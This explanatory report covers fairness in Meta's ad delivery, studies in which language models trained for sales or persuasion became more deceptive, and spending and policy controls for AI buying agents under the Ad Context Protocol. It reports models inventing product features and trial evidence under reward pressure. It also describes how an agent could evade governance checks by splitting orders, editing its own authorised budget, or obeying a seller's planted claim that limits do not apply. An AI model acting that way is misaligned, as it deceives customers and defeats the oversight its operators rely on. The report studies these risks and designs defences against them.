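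Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, looked for both causes on Facebook, spending over $8,500 on hundreds of ads. To isolate the effect of price, they targeted identical ads at the same audience with different budgets. The people who saw the ads were over 55% men when the budget was very low and under 45% men when it was high. We would expect this if women were more expensive to reach, because an ad with a small budget would lose most of the auctions for them.

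The researchers then kept the targeting fixed and changed the ad. A bodybuilding ad could reach an audience that was over 80% male, and a cosmetics ad one that was over 90% female. To test whether viewers caused this by clicking on what interested them, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but software could still read the image. The audiences still differed, so Facebook's software was probably using the picture itself to predict who would respond.

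Job ads with identical targeting showed the same pattern. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an 85% female audience, and ads for taxi companies reached a 75% Black audience. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was just over half Black. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers used lists of Black people from some regions and white people from others, then inferred viewers' race from their location.

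Ali and colleagues caution that their own ads can't show how housing and job ads are delivered in general. But their experiments show that rules about targeting aren't enough to prevent skewed delivery. Facebook had already agreed in a settlement to stop housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting by age or gender, but none of the skew in these tests came from targeting.

### What Meta agreed to

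The US housing department had accused Facebook of enabling violations of the Fair Housing Act, and Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system created discrimination. The case passed to the Justice Department, which filed its complaint on 21 June 2022. A court approved the settlement six days later. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists the main terms. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the most the Act allowed but trivial for a company of its size. For housing ads, it also stopped using a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and it promised not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options related to protected characteristics.

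The most demanding term required Meta to build new software, which it called the Variance Reduction System (VRS). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, this was the first time a court had supervised how Meta targets and delivers ads.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a technical paper by Meta's engineers, describes the design. The software first works out who could have seen the ad by counting all the ads that people who fit the advertiser's targeting saw on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. If women saw 55% of those ads, the eligible share for women is 55%. In practice, Meta uses a sample of about 6,000 people.

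Next, the software counts the displays of the housing ad itself. If 45% of them went to women, the delivered share is ten percentage points too low. The general formula adds up the gaps for every group and halves the total:

variance = ½ · Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

This is the smallest fraction of the displays that Meta would have to move from one group to another to make the shares match. Statisticians use "variance" to mean something else.

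Meta takes users' sex from what they state in their profiles. It keeps no record of their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes using census figures. After a batch of people have seen the ad, the software estimates how many belong to each of four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and other), adds random noise to the totals to protect individuals' privacy, and updates the ad's running count.

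The software acts on these counts at each later auction. One model handles sex and another handles race. Each receives the direction of the ad's current imbalance and a numerical summary of what the user has done on Meta's platforms, and predicts whether showing the ad to this person would narrow the gap. The summary leaves out race and sex, but the models can work only if the rest of a person's behaviour gives some clue to them. If the two models disagree, the software doesn't raise the bid. The ad then competes with:

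total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality score

Meta chose a multiplier large enough to lift a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. One version of the system only raised bids, while another also lowered them for people in over-served groups, usually by enough to put the ad last.

In a two-week live test, Timmaraju and colleagues measured how many ads had a variance above 10%. Only raising bids cut that number by 54% for sex and 30% for race, while using both increases and decreases cut it by 76% for sex and 54% for race. Lowering bids helps to close the gap, but it does so by showing the ad less often to one group, which may not benefit the other group.

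### The targets and the reviewer's figures

Most instructions to advertising software are much vaguer than this settlement. The parties agreed on the quantity to limit, the thresholds, the measurement method, the deadlines and an outside firm to check the results. Advertisers also could not buy an exemption, whereas an agent in Alibaba's benchmark can exceed its cost limit if the extra conversions outweigh the penalty.

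The targets are for coverage, the share of housing ads with a variance at or below 5% or 10%. They rose in three steps during 2023, according to a letter the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sent the court on behalf of both parties. The reviewer is Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. The table gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 displays and the coverage in Guidehouse's first report and its fifth, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

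| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Coverage, first report | Coverage, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 89.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 77.2% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 56.7% | 68.8% |

Meta passed all of these tests. At the end of 2023, it came closer to missing one of the separate targets for all ads with at least 300 displays. Guidehouse's report for that period shows that 81.3% of those ads were within the 10% limit for race, against a target of 80.1%.

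Meta can pass even if nearly one in five of the larger ads exceed the 10% limit for race, by any amount. The formula also gives small groups weak protection. If Black people make up 10% of the eligible audience, an ad that reaches none of them still counts as compliant, because the variance is exactly 10% when the other groups' shares rise to fill the gap.

Guidehouse recalculated coverage and matched Meta's figures to a tenth of a percentage point, but it used totals that Meta had supplied, so the match offers limited reassurance. Guidehouse also ran artificial data through Meta's process to check the sampling and the race estimates, a more useful test. It did not buy ads to see who received them, and Meta gave it no information about costs.

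### What happened when outsiders tested it

For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) at Princeton and the University of Southern California bought ads and ran each one twice, once with the system switched on by declaring it a housing ad, and once without the declaration. Meta may reject real housing ads that advertisers don't declare, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ran for a day with a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

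The system substantially reduced skew by race. In all 18 pairs of ads that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. Skew by sex was much smaller to begin with, as the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 ads without the system.

This result may be flawed because the researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares. They estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of the ads that had the system switched on, which assumes the system works and would make those ads look close to the target almost automatically. When they uploaded their lists, Meta matched more white people than Black people to accounts, and the matched audience was about 43% Black. The average delivered share was 42%, so the estimate was probably about right.

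Across all 36 pairs, Imana and colleagues found that ads with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. The two versions of each ad went to different people to avoid competing with each other, so differences in competition from other advertisers add some noise. The comparison also includes the effects of anything else Meta does differently for declared housing ads. But the direction of the result is plausible, because software that passes up cheap displays to correct an imbalance has to buy more expensive displays or buy fewer.

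The landlord's campaign shows how such a cost arises. The table assumes that men and women each have an eligible share of 50%.

| How the landlord's $100 is spent | Displays to men | Displays to women | Variance | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most clicks, no limit | 20,000 | 0 | 50% | 200 |
| Most clicks within a 10% limit | 9,677 | 6,452 | 10% | 161 |
| Equal displays | 7,692 | 7,692 | 0% | 154 |

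The 10% limit costs the landlord about a fifth of the clicks. Going the rest of the way to equality costs only seven more.

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could do better. They compared one $20 campaign under Meta's system with four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of the 36 comparisons, the divided budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. This is good evidence that Meta's method is wasteful. It doesn't show that a fair ad can cost no more than an unrestricted one, because the comparison was only with Meta's system. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal displays. If the landlord spent $50 on each sex, women would get 6,250 of the 16,250 displays, and the variance would be 11.5%, which misses the target.

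Most advertisers don't know their audience's race, and the settlement rules out targeting housing ads by race. Meta would therefore have to divide the budget for advertisers, using the estimates it already makes.

### Meeting the target without helping anyone

The targets allow Meta to close a gap by showing an ad to fewer people. If Meta showed the landlord's ad to 1,000 men and 1,000 women and then stopped, the variance would be zero, even though equal displays with the full budget would have reached 7,000 women. Imana and colleagues found signs of this with the hair-product ad, which normally reaches more Black people and more women. In four of the six pairs, both groups compared saw the ad less when the system was on. In a fifth pair, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain for the other. Six small tests of one ad can't show how often this happens with housing ads, but a rule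 that total displays must not fall would prevent it.

The formula also counts displays instead of people. An ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. Counting the number of people reached would fix this, and Meta already reports that number to advertisers.

Every ad counts equally towards coverage, however many times it is displayed. Imana and colleagues used 32,867 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads and calculated that exempting the largest 19% would leave 79% of all displays outside the limit. They have no evidence that Meta exempts large ads, and Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence that it doesn't. Coverage was higher for ads with more than 1,000 displays than for the group that included smaller ads, but an ad with 1,000 displays is still very small. Separate coverage targets for small and large ads would resolve the question.

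The race estimates could hide some skew. If an audience had only two groups and the estimate put one person in five in the wrong group, a true variance of 15% would appear as 9%, and the ad would pass. Guidehouse found that coverage depends on how confident the software must be before it assigns someone to a group. It accepted Meta's 50% cut-off because that is common practice, but that doesn't show how many people the software misclassifies. Asking users for their race would be more accurate, but many would refuse or object to Meta holding the answer.

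The settlement also covers little of the advertising that affects people's prospects. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, the advocacy group Upturn's guide to the Imana study, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that a fair system should cover job, credit, insurance, education and health-care ads, and characteristics such as disability and national origin. The Justice Department's complaint listed seven protected characteristics, but Meta's targets cover only sex and estimated race. They also treat the two separately, so an ad could reach the right share of women and the right share of Black people while reaching very few Black women.

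Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, as it had announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). It works much less well for those ads. Black people received 43% to 44% of the hair-product ad's displays when Imana and colleagues declared it as a housing ad, 55% to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit ad, and 60% to 65% when they made no declaration. With the job and credit declarations, the variance stayed above 10%. Meta has published no targets for these categories to compare these results with.

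### After June 2026

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether the parties extended it, or whether Meta still runs the system on housing ads at the same strength. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no reviewer's report after the fifth, whose data end in August 2024.

Without an extension, Meta no longer has to meet the coverage targets or submit to Guidehouse's checks, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. Meta has some reason to keep the system, since removing it would risk another lawsuit, but it also has a reason to relax the system, because advertisers get more for their money when it is off. Judging by the job and credit ads, a voluntary version may be considerably weaker.

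Meta tells advertisers how an ad's audience divides by sex, age and region, so a landlord whose ad goes mostly to men can see this and change the campaign. But Meta doesn't report the audience's race, where the outside tests found the larger problem.

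## Language models trained to sell: higher sales and more deception

Bidding agents choose where an ad appears and what to pay for it, but a language model can now write the ad itself. A business can train the model on past results, so that it learns to write more like the ads that sold. Batu El and James Zou, in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), tested what else the model learns. They report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the model had instructions to stay truthful. ("Moloch" is a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off.)

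### Pitches, customers and a judge

El and Zou, both at Stanford University, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. Each model read product descriptions from Amazon and wrote one-paragraph sales pitches. The researchers prompted it to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated the customers by playing 20 characters, including a washed-up British actor. The characters came from popular films, according to *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an independent summary of the study. Each character read two pitches at a time and chose which one to buy from, and a majority vote decided the winner.

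The researchers then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the winning pitches and discards the losing ones. Text feedback also trains it to predict what the characters thought about both pitches. A complaint that a pitch leaves out what the product is made of, for instance, gives the model more information than a lost vote does.

The researchers measured sales by having the trained and untrained versions of a model compete for the same customers. A "sale" meant that a character chose one version's pitch over the other's. There was no price, and the character had to choose one of the two. The researchers measured deception by asking a larger model, GPT-4o, whether each pitch encouraged or excused conduct that American consumer law would probably treat as unfair or deceptive.

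One of the products was a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch advertised "high-quality materials", which El and Zou consider a grey area. After training with text feedback, it advertised "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentions silicone. They count this as clear misrepresentation. The case may be silicone, so the claim is unsupported rather than known to be false.

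### Where 6.3% and 14.0% come from

El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The table shows both versions.

| Customers | Model and training | Choices won against untrained model | Pitches flagged before | Pitches flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film characters | Qwen, rejection | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
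| Film characters | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Film characters | Llama, rejection | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Film characters | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen, rejection | 54.0% | 1.17% | 1.27% | +8.5% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen, text feedback | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.24% | +6.0% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama, rejection | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% | +10.7% |
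| Demographic profiles | Llama, text feedback | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% | +46.7% |

The 6.3% is in percentage points, meaning that the trained Llama model won 56.3% of the choices, where an even contest would give it 50%. The 14.0% is a relative increase in a small deception rate, about a third of a percentage point. The two figures also come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning produced a gain of 6.3 points with 5.7% more deception, and text feedback produced a gain of 5.9 points with 14.0% more deception.

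The published rates are consistent with 1,024 pitches in each of three runs. If that is right, the 14.0% increase is from 70 flagged pitches to 80, and chance alone would typically change that difference by about 12 pitches. The eight comparisons together are stronger evidence. Deception rose in all of them, and flagged pitches were about 21% more common overall after training. That increase is roughly two and a half times the typical chance variation, so it is probably real, but small.

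Sales and deception did not always rise together. With the film characters, Qwen's deception rate rose by more than half while its sales hardly changed. With the demographic profiles, text feedback raised Qwen's sales by almost 8 points and added very little deception. In a parallel test on social-media posts, invented figures became nearly three times as common in Qwen's posts after text feedback, but less common in Llama's.

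### Why the instruction to be truthful loses

The instruction appears in the prompt, but training depends only on votes. The model learns to imitate a winning pitch even if it contains an invented feature, and learns nothing from the accuracy of a pitch that loses.

Suppose a model invents a feature in 1% of its pitches, and those pitches win 60% of the time while the others win about half. Training on the winning pitches raises the share with invented features to 1.2%. If the advantage stays the same, ten rounds of training raise the share to nearly 6%.

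Such a reward doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from deception, so honest persuasion can also score well. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* that logical argument was associated with larger changes of mind, as were fabrication and misrepresentation.

Competition makes the trade-off between sales and deception worse for sellers as a group. A seller with a trained model wins 56% of choices against a rival with an untrained one, but if the rival trains its model equally well, each wins 50%. Neither then gains sales from the other, and both publish more unsupported claims than before training.

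### How well the result holds up

El and Zou checked the sales result with people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This is good evidence that the persuasion carries over to humans. But the participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. They spent no money and never received the product, so the test couldn't measure how often buyers would return products that didn't match the pitch.

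Using simulated customers is a smaller weakness in a study if software does the shopping. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models a choice between an honest listing and one with invented features. Even the least susceptible model chose the dishonest listing 80% of the time when that listing contained a single invented feature.

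Using GPT-4o as the judge is a more serious problem. El and Zou compared its verdicts with a human's on 20 pitches, and the verdicts matched on 18. Only ten of the 20 pitches were honest, which is too few to rule out a small rate of false alarms. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged just 1% of honest pitches, those errors would make up more than 40% of the pitches it flagged from the untrained Llama model. El and Zou also asked GPT-4o about unlawful conduct in general, and didn't ask it to check each claim against the product description.

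Wei and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and Princeton, avoided that difficulty by using criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. Models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor, and a larger model played a juror. The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for using the right format. When the juror started at 10%, the smaller model raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after 100 training steps. The number of invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six.

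The behaviour also carried over to a task the models had not trained on, in which a seller persuades someone to view a house. A courtroom is very different from a shop, and the judge was again a language model. But another team also found an increase, and a much larger one, when training was more intense and the facts were easier to check.

Neither team trained a model at the current frontier, but Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open models with prompts alone. When told to win at all costs, the four models invented between 43% and 93% of the attributes they added to listings, depending on the model and on which of six honesty instructions it received. Only a warning that lies would damage the seller's reputation helped much, and it worked on just two of the four models.

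### Rewarding truth

The most direct remedy is to make truthfulness part of the reward. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misleading or coercive tactic the judge found. The number of such tactics per trial fell by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter, compared with three-quarters or more without the penalty. Combining the penalty with written guidance and clean examples from a stronger model worked best.

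This penalty is a soft constraint, like the cost limit in Alibaba's benchmark, so inventing evidence still increases the model's reward if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3. The penalty also applies only once per kind of tactic, so after the first invention in a trial, further inventions add no penalty. That may help explain why coercion fell more than distortion did. Since the same judge supplied the penalties and scored the results, the models may also have partly learned to write inventions that the judge misses.

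Teaching a model to recognise false claims doesn't replace the penalty. Wei and colleagues trained their models to spot fabricated evidence with nearly perfect accuracy, but the models kept using misleading tactics about as often as before.

A marketplace can penalise deception without knowing the facts about each product. Yang and colleagues simulated one that lowered a seller's reputation score when complaints rose above the level honest sellers receive by mistake. Honest sellers lost no sales under this rule, whereas they lost 9% under a flat penalty on every complaint. But the reputation rule alone barely changed what the models wrote. Fabrication fell sharply only when the software also prompted a model whose score had dropped to reconsider its recent changes.

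### Checking claims against a fact sheet

An advertiser usually knows the facts about its product, so it can run a separate check on the model's ads before publishing them. Software extracts each claim from the draft, looks for it in the product record, and blocks the ad if the record doesn't support the claim. The check is a hard constraint because no increase in sales can override it, but it is only as reliable as the matching of claims to the record.

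*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) offers some support for working from a record. It describes a system that wrote property descriptions from supplied facts such as price and number of bedrooms. The system's descriptions were mostly faithful to the listings, and more faithful than those by human estate agents. But when GPT-4o judged more loosely worded attributes, its ranking of the systems differed from people's. A fact sheet is less useful for checking whether materials are "high-quality" than whether a case is silicone.

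*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes a similar system for online retail that combines live product data with fixed rules and a language-model reviewer. It reports fewer errors and more clicks and sales, which suggests that ads can be more accurate without performing worse.

A person could approve every claim instead, and would be better at judging vague language and context, but reading every pitch takes a long time. For a shop with 10,000 pitches, it takes 83 hours at 30 seconds each. Suppose 260 of those pitches contain an unsupported claim, about the rate in El and Zou's headline case. If software catches 90% of the bad pitches and wrongly stops 2% of the good ones, a person has only 429 to read, which takes less than four hours, but 26 bad pitches get through.

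Neither the software nor a hurried reviewer will reliably catch what a pitch leaves out. One product in El and Zou's data is a refurbished Samsung watch. A pitch could describe its GPS and heart-rate sensor accurately, never mention that it is refurbished, and still pass a check of every claim. The fact sheet therefore needs to list what the ad must say as well as what it may say.

Selective emphasis may be more common than fabrication. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) examined chatbots that tried to steer people towards sponsored books. Fabrication was 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others, but superlatives and emotional language, which a fact check would almost never catch, were 96 points more common.

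### What field tests of AI-written ads measure

Meta has trained a model on advertising results and tested it in a real market. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a scoring model on pairs of ads that differed only in their text, so that it could predict which would get more clicks. They then trained a language model to write text that scored well:

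reward = predicted appeal − β · (drift from the original model) − α · (length)

The formula has no term for accuracy, but it penalises the model for drifting far from the curated ads it had learned to imitate.

In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers in 2024, the click rate was about 3.3% for advertisers with the new model and 3.1% for those with the older one. This is a relative increase of 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13%. The main results cover clicks and the number of texts advertisers created, so they don't show whether false claims became more common. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear training signal.

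In a larger study, researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Columbia and Harvard analysed more than 16 billion showings of display ads from 7,000 advertisers. MediaPost reports that AI-made ads had a click rate of 0.76%, against 0.65% for human-made ones, but that the two performed about equally under tight statistical controls. These studies show that AI-written ads can compete for clicks, but no field study has tested whether training on real customers' responses makes ads less truthful.

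### Who answers for a false claim

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The rule applies whether an employee or a program wrote the ad, and the commission doesn't have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive anyone. If the watch case isn't silicone, the shop that published the claim is responsible for it. An advertising agency that helped produce the ad can also be liable if it knew, or should have known, that the claim was false.

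In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about bereavement fares from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The case concerned customer service rather than advertising, and it doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a shop that blames its ad-writing software would be making much the same argument.

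Meta's tool required advertisers to select each text before it ran, so they can't easily deny responsibility for it later. Responsibility is less clear if a platform's software writes and publishes a false claim without showing it to the advertiser. The advertiser may still have to answer to customers and regulators, and then try to recover the cost from the platform under their contract.

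## What buying agents may decide without a person: agency rules and the Ad Context Protocol

An advertiser accountable for its agent's work needs to settle in advance which decisions the agent may make alone. A buying agent can choose sellers, agree prices and commit money within minutes. The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), an open standard for how such agents deal with sellers, lets a buyer set limits that other software can check. Some advertisers and agencies also have their own rules. The protocol's biggest gap is that sellers don't have to support the check.

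### From brief to booked campaign

AdCP is a project of AgenticAdvertising.Org, a trade association in which brands, agencies, publishers and technology companies have equal votes. AdCP runs on MCP and A2A, two general protocols that let AI agents use software tools and exchange messages. It adds a shared vocabulary for advertising, so an agent can ask any participating seller what is available, place an order and collect delivery reports in the same format.

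Suppose a larger version of the boot shop spends $60,000 a month on ads and wants $18,000 of online video in October. Its agent asks sellers which features they support, then sends each a brief describing the hillwalkers it wants to reach. The seller replies with products and prices. The agent can refine the offer until the seller commits to a firm price, which is held until a stated time. To accept, the agent creates the purchase and divides the $18,000 into packages with separate budgets. PPC Land's *Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) launches for advertising automation* describes this structure in the protocol's launch version. The agent then uploads the ads, reads the delivery reports and makes changes. For guaranteed bookings, some sellers need a person to sign the order before the campaign goes live.

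Even a dropped connection can cost money. Suppose the agent orders an $8,000 package and gets no reply. Every order carries a unique key, so if the agent resends the identical order with the same key, the seller should recognise it and not book it twice. But a language model might instead conclude that the order failed and ask for a slightly different package at $7,500. According to AdCP's developer reference (2026), a changed plan counts as a new intention and needs a new key. If the first order did go through, the shop has now bought $15,500 of video. Sellers may also declare that they don't detect duplicates, in which case the agent has to look up its existing orders before it tries again.

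### How IAB Tech Lab's standards differ

Agile Brand Guide's *Ad Context Protocol (AdCP)* places AdCP at the level of the campaign, so AdCP doesn't run auctions. OpenRTB, a long-established standard from the online advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, covers the single auction. At $12 per thousand displays, $18,000 buys 1.5 million. A person can approve that purchase but not each display, so limits on individual auctions have to be in the bidding agent's settings.

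IAB Tech Lab's Agentic RTB Framework, from late 2025, lets one company's software run inside another company's platform so that it can act within the time an auction allows. IAB Tech Lab also has a broader set of agent standards called AAMP, which Fluency, an advertising-software vendor, describes as working together with AdCP. Fluency argues that firms need to pair these standards with software that follows fixed rules. This claim suits a software vendor, but it is correct, because a standard can ensure that a seller understands an order but not that the order is sensible.

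In April 2026 IAB Tech Lab launched a Programmatic Governance Council to outline workflows, a governance framework and guidance on auction transparency. The first participants included WPP, Disney, Amazon Ads and The Trade Desk, according to Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying*. Such guidance may shape contracts and habits, but it can't block an order placed when no one is watching, which AdCP's campaign governance is meant to do.

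### Which limits a buyer can write down

The buyer records its limits in a campaign plan. The sample plan in AdCP's guide authorises $500,000, with 55% for online video, 30% for display and 15% for audio. It also names two policies, one on children's online privacy in the United States and one on alcohol advertising. The table lists the main limits in the plan and related parts of the protocol, and the decisions each leaves to the firm.

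| Subject | What the buyer can state | What the firm still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | One sum for all purchases under the plan | How fast the agent may spend it |
| Channels | The share for each channel | What evidence justifies a different split |
| Moving money | How much the agent may move by itself, or no limit | Whether to count each move or the running total |
| Rules | Published policies, plus the buyer's own restrictions | How to treat unclear cases |
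| Human review | Required for every action, or not | Who reviews, and what they look at |
| Where ads run | Lists of sites, apps and programmes, and subjects to avoid | Who keeps the lists up to date |
| Guaranteed bookings | A viewability floor, a limit on fake traffic, whose count decides the bill | Which terms to give up if the seller refuses |

The buyer's own restrictions can add to the published policies but can't relax them. Under version 3.1, which was in general release by June 2026, a brand also can't weaken its parent company's compliance rules.

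Before version 3.0 of AdCP, a single setting controlled both how freely the agent could move money and whether a person had to be involved. Its three levels were full authority, limited authority and human approval. According to AdCP's *Release notes*, version 3.0 split this setting into a threshold for moving budget and a separate switch for human review. The split is useful because the threshold protects the advertiser's money, while human review is mainly for campaigns that can harm people who see the ads or people who are not shown them.

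Buyers can't turn off human review for some campaigns. The AdCP (2026) software library lists four categories that require it: fair housing, fair lending, fair employment and pharmaceutical advertising. A policy based on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses also requires it. A plan in any of these categories is invalid if human review is switched off, and removing the requirement later takes a recorded human override.

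The library's justification for this rule, that European law prohibits solely automated decisions that affect people, overstates the law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and allows exceptions. The AI Act's list includes systems that place targeted job ads, but the Act requires human oversight of them rather than banning them. AdCP's rule is therefore stricter than the law in places, which is reasonable for a default.

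The rule also depends on somebody putting the campaign in the right category. If a landlord's agent categorises an ad for a flat as general retail, the plan can pass without human review. The review setting is a yes or a no, so it can't record how long the reviewer spent on the plan. Even a careful reviewer might miss the skewed delivery that Meta's system was built to correct, because it appears only after the ads start running.

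### Who checks a purchase

A governance agent, which is software acting for the buyer, compares each action with the plan. The buying agent submits its intended actions to the governance agent for approval. Before committing any of the budget, the seller must also request approval from the governance agent, using access details the buyer supplied in advance. AdCP lets a buyer register up to ten governance agents with a seller, so a drug company could use one for budgets and another for medical rules.

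The second check is the valuable one because a buying agent that misinterprets its instructions may also fail to request approval, or may misdescribe its plan when it does. The seller sends the governance agent a separate request about the order the seller actually received.

The governance agent can approve the purchase, deny it or set conditions, such as a smaller budget. If it sets conditions, the buying agent has to change the order and ask again. Approvals expire. They come with a digital signature, which sellers could choose to verify in version 3.0 and must verify in version 3.1, according to AdCP's *Interface CheckGovernanceResponse*. The seller learns whether the purchase is approved but not how much money remains in the plan. This protects the buyer, because a seller who knew $400,000 was left might be less willing to lower its price.

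A log records the checks, their outcomes, and a fingerprint of the plan version the governance agent used. Anyone with that version can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that it matches. A match shows which rules applied to the purchase, but not whether those rules were good.

Several things can stop the check from working as a hard constraint:

- Support for governance is optional for sellers. If the shop's agent buys from a seller without it, the only check left is the one the agent requests itself.
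- The governance agent can run in enforcement, advisory or audit mode. As the names suggest, only the first is meant to block a purchase. The records didn't show which mode was active until version 3.0.1, so a log from an audit could look the same as one from real enforcement.
- AdCP labelled the whole feature experimental in version 3.0, which means that the rules can change with six weeks' notice.

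An advertiser can deal with the first problem by letting its agent buy only from sellers that declare support. That may rule out good sellers, so a reasonable compromise is to set aside a small separate budget for sellers that don't declare it and have a person approve each order from it.

Other weaknesses depend on how the firm sets up the check. When a governance agent denies a purchase, AdCP suggests reducing it, splitting it into smaller transactions or asking a person with authority to spend more. Splitting is harmless if the objection was to the size of one booking. But if the shop requires a person's approval for any order above $10,000, an agent that fails to get $18,000 of video approved could place two orders of $9,000 without asking anyone. The shop should apply its threshold to the running total with each seller over a week or month.

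Orders that arrive close together can also push spending over a budget limit. Suppose a plan authorises $500,000, the agent has committed $400,000, and two orders of $80,000 each arrive at almost the same moment. Each fits within the remaining $100,000, but together they bring the total to $560,000. The buying agent reports each outcome after the purchase, so a governance agent that relies only on those reports would approve both. To prevent this, the governance agent needs to reserve the money when it approves the first order.

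Permission to change the plan should belong to a person or to a separate system that the buying agent can't use. AdCP's guide instructs AI agents on both registering a plan and checking purchases against it. If the shop gives the same agent permission to do both, the agent could raise its authorised budget from $60,000 to $80,000 and then pass every check. The log would show the new version, but someone would have to check the log to notice the change.

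Policy checks are also less certain than budget checks, which are arithmetic. Deciding whether an audience is too young for a beer ad, for example, may require judgment. A governance agent can attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each problem it finds. AdCP's documentation gives the examples of 0.95 for a definite violation and 0.6 for one that depends on who turns out to be in the audience. Blocking everything above 0.5 will stop some good purchases, while blocking only above 0.9 will let some bad ones through. Sending a person only the uncertain cases uses their time better than sending everything.

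### Limits in a prompt and limits in the payment system

Writing "never spend more than $3,000 a day" in an agent's instructions is much easier than setting up a governance agent, and it usually works, but nothing outside the model enforces the limit. The model may stop following it during a long task, or lack the information that another agent has already spent $2,500. A dishonest seller could also claim, in a product description the model reads, that the usual limits don't apply to this offer. In El and Zou's experiment, an instruction to stay truthful didn't stop the models from making more unsupported claims after training.

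One anonymous participant at Digiday's May 2026 summit thought that an agent would "reinterpret your intent over time" and break out of its limits because its data seemed to justify doing so. This is an opinion, but it describes a real weakness of limits that the agent itself applies. If the agent can weigh a limit against expected sales, even a firmly worded limit is a soft constraint.

A payment or booking system can refuse an order regardless of what the agent decides. AdCP's account records, for example, can include a credit limit, which is the largest unpaid balance the seller will allow. But separate limits can together exceed the budget. If five sellers each allow the shop $20,000 of credit, its agent can run up $100,000 of debt in a month when the budget is $60,000. A company card with a $60,000 limit would cap spending across all five, but advertisers often pay after the ads have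 run, so a refused charge may come too late to prevent the overspending.

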